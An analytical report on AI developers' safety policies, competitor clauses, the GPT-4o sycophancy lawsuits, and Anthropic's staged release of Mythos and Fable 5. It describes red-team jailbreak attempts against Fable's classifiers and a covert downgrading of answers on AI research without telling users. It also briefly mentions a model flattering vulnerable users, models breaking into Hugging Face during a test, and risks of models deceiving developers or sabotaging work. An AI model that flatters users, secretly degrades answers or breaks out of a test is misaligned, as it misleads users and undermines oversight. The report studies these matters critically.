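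OpenAI found GPT-4o itself difficult to withdraw. It tried to replace the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Officials said in internal meetings that they did so partly because the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. By then, according to OpenAI, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. One of them said the model had talked him out of suicide, and thousands signed petitions to keep it.

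### The pull of engagement

The pressure to please users returned within months of the postmortem. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

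In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman went further and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", giving the top of the LM Arena rankings as an example of a goal. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from its strengths. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that it produced a "wow" rise in engagement.

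OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. Another spokeswoman said it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. A target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered a safety standard to reach it, and GPT-5.2 arrived that same month with extra safeguards. But the target rewards staff for raising the same kind of metric that OpenAI wrongly trusted in April. ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

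### The lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits about GPT-4o cover much more than the few days when HH was live. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the April update, and died in April. The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). Other plaintiffs say the chatbot reinforced their delusions.

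Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse the company of using sycophancy to make users dependent, and of rushing from one release to the next with insufficient testing. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

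The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they say that OpenAI failed to test GPT-4o for flattery than if they say it rushed the tests. The best public evidence of rushing is the single week of tests before the model's launch in May 2024. But those tests looked for catastrophic risks, and several more weeks of them would probably not have revealed that the model flattered vulnerable people.

OpenAI has called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. After the Raine family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It does not accept that its chatbot caused these illnesses, and says it is unclear how large a part AI played and whether those affected would have become ill anyway.

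The rulings reported so far are procedural, and none decides whether ChatGPT caused a death or whether OpenAI tested it adequately. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The coordinated suits numbered 33 by December 1 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

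A separate case in federal court concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT, according to the lawsuit, supported his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to halt the case in favour of the state cases, but he refused. He explained, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about. If other judges take the same view, what OpenAI's testers wrote about HH before its release could become important evidence in cases where the harm came later.

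## What written safety policies say when a rival ships first

No written rule obliged OpenAI to stop when its testers had doubts about the April 2025 update. Developers have published rules, called frontier safety policies, for the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. These policies specify the safeguards those abilities require, ideally long before anyone has set a launch date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

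Written safety policies matter most when a competitor has just launched and managers want to respond. By May 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic had a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safety requirements if rivals proceed without them.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the procedure ran roughly as follows:

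1. Engineers checked whether a new model was much stronger than the last one to go through full testing. If it was, or if six months of improvements had built up, full testing began.
2. Testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. They used a version without safety training and considered what a realistic attacker could add with better tools and fine-tuning.
3. The company compared the results with the threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
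4. If the model might have crossed the threshold, the company had to show that its safeguards withstood persistent attempts at misuse. In the meantime it could use a stopgap, such as passing dangerous subjects to a weaker model. If no stopgap was good enough, it had to withdraw the model.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. They told the board before going ahead, and the company published a summary of the evidence at release.

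If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, even without proof that the model was dangerous. This rule is valuable when time is short, because it makes an inconclusive test count against the release.

The procedure led Anthropic to activate its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025 as a precaution, without being certain that a model needed them. Anthropic (2026) says the policy also led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests. But eight days before the activation, the company narrowed the standard by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but the standard is less reassuring because Anthropic changed it so soon before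 having to meet it.

A safety policy can also create deadline pressure. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company finished one round three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Thresholds also became harder to apply as models improved. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that a model would help a real attacker. Anthropic supported a trial in a working laboratory, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The threshold for automating AI research was also hard to apply. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the judgment relied on assessments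 "more subjective than we would like", and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Who can say no

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. None of these arrangements gives an outside tester a veto.

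The people who prepare the evidence also matter. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments.

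By May 2025, another footnote in Anthropic's policy had created a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did this, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

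GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped the unilateral promise to pause that had been in every earlier version. The main reason, according to the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

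The company's other reasons in February were that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no single company could put some of the necessary safeguards in place alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that promises to pause until it has such security might have to pause indefinitely.

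Anthropic replaced the promise with public safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. It grades itself on the goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It also made some commitments that depend on its rivals. The two that can delay a release apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
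|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
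| A rival has or will soon have such a model, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | None specific to this situation |

Anthropic's list contains only the first three situations. The fourth covers all remaining cases, including the one where a careless rival ships first. The company says it remains free to pause in any situation and would strongly consider doing so. It used that freedom in November 2026, when Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next model. But outsiders can't hold the company to a pause, because it promised only to consider one.

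The new policy adds one check when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that METR's Chris Painter liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports and safety goals that outsiders can check, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company rationalises one small step after another. The headline also placed the rewrite in the wake of a Pentagon pressure campaign against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use Claude, which is a different matter from when Anthropic should pause, so the timing is suggestive but doesn't show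 that the campaign led to the rewrite.

### OpenAI's two levels and its competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must have them while developing a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, because of its hacking abilities.

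The same version introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first:

- confirm rigorously that the rival has done this;
- judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
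- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but they would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would now succeed. The only condition that could prevent this is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. OpenAI could argue that attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model.

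On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports the company's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical level. Experience with a dangerous model is a good reason to improve the rules, but it also gives a company a motive to make them easier to meet.

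OpenAI used its existing thresholds when it assessed Astra in September. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the framework by early December, so it should still be judged by the competitor clause of April 2025.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind added a looser clause about competitors to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not promise to stay safer than its rivals, or to announce a decision not to adopt measures because rivals hadn't.

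That version also required an internal body to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before a model with dangerous abilities became generally available. It was in force in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. A company can therefore give the public access to a model before its own policy requires approval.

Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a high-risk model had to stay with a small research team until Meta reduced the risk to moderate, and Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model if it could not reduce the danger. But Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's public model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack. Meta did not say it would read the rule this way.

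xAI used numbers. Its August 2025 policy accepted a model for release if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check a rule like that, but a model could meet it while lying 49% of the time. xAI also described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". METR's comparison lists no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy and no commitment on how often to run tests.

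### Staged access, testing time and evidence for expansion

These policies mostly decide whether a developer may release a model, and leave open how quickly it may widen access.

| Policy | Staged access | Minimum testing time | Evidence needed to widen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Allowed for vetted users in limited cases | At least "many dozens of hours" of expert attacks per subject, as an expectation | Experts fail to get seriously dangerous help |
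| Anthropic, May 2025 | Allowed for trusted users, considered for models with advanced hacking abilities | None | No figure, but the company must say in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Part of its current safeguards | None | No specific result |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One possible safeguard | None | No specific result |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not required | None | An approved safety case, with no set result |
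| Meta, 2025 | High-risk models stay with researchers | None | Risk falls to moderate |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not required | None | Scores on selected tests |

Anthropic came closest to conditional expansion in May 2025, when it required itself to specify in advance what evidence would show that a released model was operating within the accepted level of risk. That rule could have governed each step from a small group to the public, but Anthropic did not tie it to the number of users. The same version of its policy said testing and the decision should ideally finish within about a month, which sets a target for speed rather than a guaranteed minimum. The European Commission's code goes further toward a minimum, with its period of 20 business days.

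One argument against fixed minimums is that four weeks may be too long for a minor update and far too short for a model with new abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August 2026 that pacing AI is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not about a set delay, according to Axios. But people disagree about how much time is enough when a rival has just launched, and a minimum would at least rule out very short periods, such as a weekend.

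### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of twelve companies. The researchers, all at the nonprofit SaferAI when they did the work, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each score.

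Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
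| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The policies are weakest on the points that matter under competitive pressure. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the policies often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

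The percentages have limits. SaferAI's own researchers took part in the earlier work that produced the benchmark. The study measured only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

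Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the industry. For example, if each company promised that a new model would add no more than 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without any company breaking its promise. If they all measured against the original level instead, a second 10% increase would exceed the limit.

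### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

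The law doesn't set the standard a model must meet. A company chooses most of its own promises and can change them, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model, and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's policy is stricter here, committing the company to publish changes by the day they take effect. Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

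New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. As signed, it takes effect at the start of 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement with the governor dropped that ban.

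Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California and EU requirements. It says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond the law. The separation is reasonable, since laws use their own definitions, but it means a company could break a well-known safety promise without breaking the law.

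### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new law. According to the group, the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

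OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

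The allegation does not establish a violation. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule all along, and it explained its reading in the system card. But it published that explanation along with the model, when any other reading would have made the release a breach. It could have clarified the rule before anyone knew which model would depend on it. The argument about autonomy is also weakened by the burden of proof that Anthropic used in 2025, under which a company without a definitive test would have had to assume that the model might have the ability.

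### The case for and against competitor clauses

A competitor clause can make a policy more honest. A company that has made an absolute promise to pause may be tempted to break it if a rival takes its customers, and may then hide the breach or reinterpret the rule. Describing the exception in advance lets the company use it openly. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, which would warn governments and customers that standards were falling. Anthropic's old promise sounded stronger, but the company withdrew it before a rival had put it in the position it feared.

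The clause can also make sense as a way to reduce harm. If a rival's public model will help anybody attack a power station, a careful company prevents little harm by blocking the same help, because attackers will use the rival's model. This holds only if the rival's model is equally capable and equally easy to get. A company that relaxes its safeguards on a stronger model gives attackers capabilities they didn't have. Cheaper or more convenient access could also bring in people who would not have bothered with the rival's model.

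The argument fails for accidents, which don't depend on an attacker choosing between companies' models. No attacker was making that choice when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one model. A rival's carelessness doesn't make a second dangerous model safe, so a clause that might be defensible for misuse should not apply to models that could cause harm on their own.

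The main objection to a competitor clause is that it becomes available just when a company wants to abandon its safeguards, after a rival has launched and customers are leaving. The company must then judge the rival's safeguards with incomplete information and a financial interest in finding them weak. Two companies could each conclude that the other was careless, and both lower their standards.

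Independent confirmation would remove part of that problem. A company could let an outside body decide whether the rival's model was as dangerous and as poorly protected as the company claimed, and could make any exception expire after a few weeks unless that body renewed it. Anthropic's requirement for approval by its board and Trust is a step in this direction, although both are part of the company's own governance. Anthropic writes that outside bodies overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is good enough.

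## Claude Mythos and Fable: held back, then released with safeguards

Anthropic's safety policy did not specify how quickly the company should widen access to a dangerous model. Anthropic had to work that out in the spring of 2026, when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, proved far better at hacking than any earlier Claude model. The company gave it to about 50 organisations in April, added about 150 more on June 2, and released a model of the same class to everyone on June 9. This is the fullest recent case of conditional expansion, because Anthropic had said in April that it needed safeguards before a public release. But it had not said how good the safeguards had to be, and it released the model publicly a week after writing that nobody had yet developed them.

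### Fifty partners in April

Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because it could write exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws.

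On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let partners such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The project offered $100 million in usage credits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was warranted. He had checked one of Anthropic's examples, a bug that could crash the operating system OpenBSD, and found the fix in OpenBSD's public records. The code surrounding the fix was about 27 years old.

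Better evidence of the danger came in May from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no commercial interest in the model. It tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

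Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the announcement Willison quotes, it said it hoped to release other models of the same class eventually, but first had to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, where a mistake would do less damage. This order was sensible, and Anthropic seems to have followed it, since outside attackers later tested similar classifiers on Claude Opus 4.8. But "progress" is not a measurable condition, so nobody outside the company could have said in April which test result would lead Anthropic to release the model to the public.

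### What the partners could and could not show

By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the 150 new organisations, which came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

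In the first eight weeks, Anthropic learned that finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. It wrote that the bottleneck was now checking the model's findings, telling the people responsible, and getting patches written and installed. This was useful to defenders, but it had little bearing on whether the model was safe to release to the public. Vetted partners have little reason to attack the model, so Anthropic could have run Glasswing for a year without learning whether its classifiers would stop a criminal.

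Anthropic also did not publish any result that the first 50 partners had to reach before it admitted the next 150. It justified the expansion by saying that more defenders needed access and that time was short. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. If so, each month without the model left a water company less time to prepare. This is a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but it does not show that wider access is safe.

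### From June 2 to June 9

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it was working "as quickly as we can" towards a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It said this would require highly robust safeguards against misuse in hacking, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". Seven days later it launched Claude Fable 5, saying that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

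The two statements can be reconciled. On June 2, Anthropic said it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, because a security engineer and a criminal often ask for the same thing. For Fable 5, it decided that a strong but imprecise safeguard was enough. The model's classifiers blocked hacking requests so broadly that the public did not get Mythos-level hacking ability at all. The blogger Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 was the model doing them.

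The June 2 post was still misleading. Anthropic must already have been preparing the launch, since customers had been trying Fable 5 in advance, but a reader would have thought a public release was a long way off.

The evidence that Anthropic cited on June 9 came from people and programs trying to break the safeguards:

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own hacking tests, with no attempt to evade the classifiers | Fable 5 made no progress |
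| An outside partner, using single requests and 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, with up to 400 turns per task | Some success on simple tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Success on individual tasks, but no general method |
| 10a Labs and ALICE | No success |
| UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

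The last result matters most because other people can copy a universal jailbreak once somebody finds one. A safeguard is therefore only as good as its performance against the most skilled attacker, and the number of failed attempts by everyone else is less informative. Mowshowitz reports from the system card that a private programme collected 2,000 submissions attacking Fable 5, none of which was a universal jailbreak. Even if those attempts had been independent and equally skilled, the 3/*n* rule would rule out only success rates above about 1 in 670.

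According to Mowshowitz, the institute needed a few hours to get the model to answer a single hacking request, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. He says the target was Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. The institute had completely broken earlier systems within a few hours, so the new safeguards were a real improvement. But two days of expert work is little effort for a gang that expects to make money from an attack, and Anthropic expected such people to try.

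Anthropic relied on monitoring, including the 30-day data retention, to notice a jailbreak before anyone used it at scale. It promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Monitoring works better against harms that grow with volume, such as thousands of small frauds, than against an intruder who needs the model only once to get into a hospital's network.

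Anthropic called the institute's testing window "brief". A few more weeks would have shown whether the partial method could become a universal one, and Anthropic published no explanation of why the launch could not wait for that. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the unprotected model too risky for the public, so if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public would have access to that model anyway. Three days after the launch, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Fable 5 later returned with a retrained classifier.

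### Wide blocking as the price of an early launch

A classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users. To stop more attackers while blocking fewer legitimate users, engineers have to build a better classifier, which takes time.

In an invented example, Fable 5 has a million sessions a day, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. Today's classifier can catch 99 of those 100 if it flags 50,000 sessions, or 5% of the total. With a higher cut-off, it flags only 1,000 sessions but catches only 60 of the 100. A better classifier could catch 99 while flagging only 1,000 sessions, but it would take three months to build. The company can therefore wrongly flag 49,901 sessions a day, miss 40 attack-planning sessions a day, or delay the release by three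 months.

Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", which meant accepting that it would annoy people. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). If a company has decided to launch early, this is the right approach, because it inconveniences the company's customers instead of exposing other people to attacks.

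The blocking was also uneven, which the average of under 5% doesn't show. Someone who used Fable 5 to write marketing copy might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist triggered one constantly, because Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough. In one exercise that Mowshowitz describes, pairs of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a research project in 16 hours. Experts estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams of generalists also beat all three teams of specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some of the expertise that amateurs would need to do dangerous biology.

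Mowshowitz defended the wide blocking by pointing out that users might wish the classifiers sent them to Opus 4.8 in 1% of sessions instead of 5%, but without the classifiers Anthropic would have held Fable 5 back and they would have had Opus 4.8 in every session. This is a fair reply to people who complained about the inconvenience, but it doesn't answer those who thought the classifiers were too weak, since for them the sensible alternative was to wait.

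### Unrestricted versions for vetted users

Trusted access restored some of the blocked abilities for people with a good reason to want them. Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, at less than half the price of Preview. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those on hacking. Joining one programme would not automatically give a partner the dangerous abilities available in the other.

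This design splits the decision to release a model into several smaller ones. In June, Anthropic could open general office work to everyone, hacking to a few hundred defenders, and biology to a small number of researchers, then widen access to each based on the evidence for that use. But it set no public conditions for widening access. It said it would add partners steadily, in consultation with the US government, and Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5.

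### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic also restricted one subject without telling users when the restriction applied. If someone asked Fable 5 for help building a leading AI model, such as designing the software that spreads training over thousands of chips, the system could make its help less effective. It could rewrite the request, alter the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

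Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have equally good safeguards. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, thought this looked more like protecting a market position. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible blocking of hacking and biology as consistent, but asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a suggestion from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI progress, it should stop using its best model for its own AI research and let everyone else have it. Howard's objection is hard to answer on safety grounds alone, because the company with the best model is most able to advance AI further.

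Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It said that Fable 5 would now visibly hand such requests to Opus 4.8, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Mowshowitz quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it to learn what sets it off, so it has to withstand more attacks. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which Anthropic said had allowed it "to ship quickly with very few false positives". The visible version would block more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

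Anthropic had therefore saved time in two ways, by blocking too much in biology and hacking and by concealing what it blocked in AI research. Blocking too much is somewhat inconvenient for users, but concealment makes them doubt every answer, because a researcher who gets a poor one can't tell whether the model failed or the company interfered. Mowshowitz argued that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have caused less disruption, and that seems right.

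### Safety limits and capacity limits

Anthropic introduced its limits on Fable 5 together, so users could easily mistake one kind for another.

| Limit at launch | Stated purpose | What was supposed to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests on hacking, biology and chemistry | Prevent misuse | More precise classifiers |
| Opus 4.8 answers requests that look like distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers | Stop developers in authoritarian countries from copying the model | More precise classifiers |
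| 30-day retention of all traffic | Detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests | Nothing stated |
| Hidden weakening of help with building leading AI models | Avoid speeding up less careful developers | Better detection |
| Subscription plans include the model only until June 22 | Keep demand within computing capacity | More computing power |

Only the subscription limit was about capacity, so Anthropic could loosen it later without new evidence about the model's safety. The classifiers applied to every public customer, including companies that paid the full price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

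### The stock market filing and the four-month claim

Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". The filing gave the company a reason to show investors a successful product, but also to avoid a disaster in the months before the sale. It isn't clear from the dates alone which mattered more. Anthropic's own statements are better evidence of haste, because it wrote repeatedly that it wanted to release the model quickly, though it didn't say whether this was because of investors, rivals or the benefits to users.

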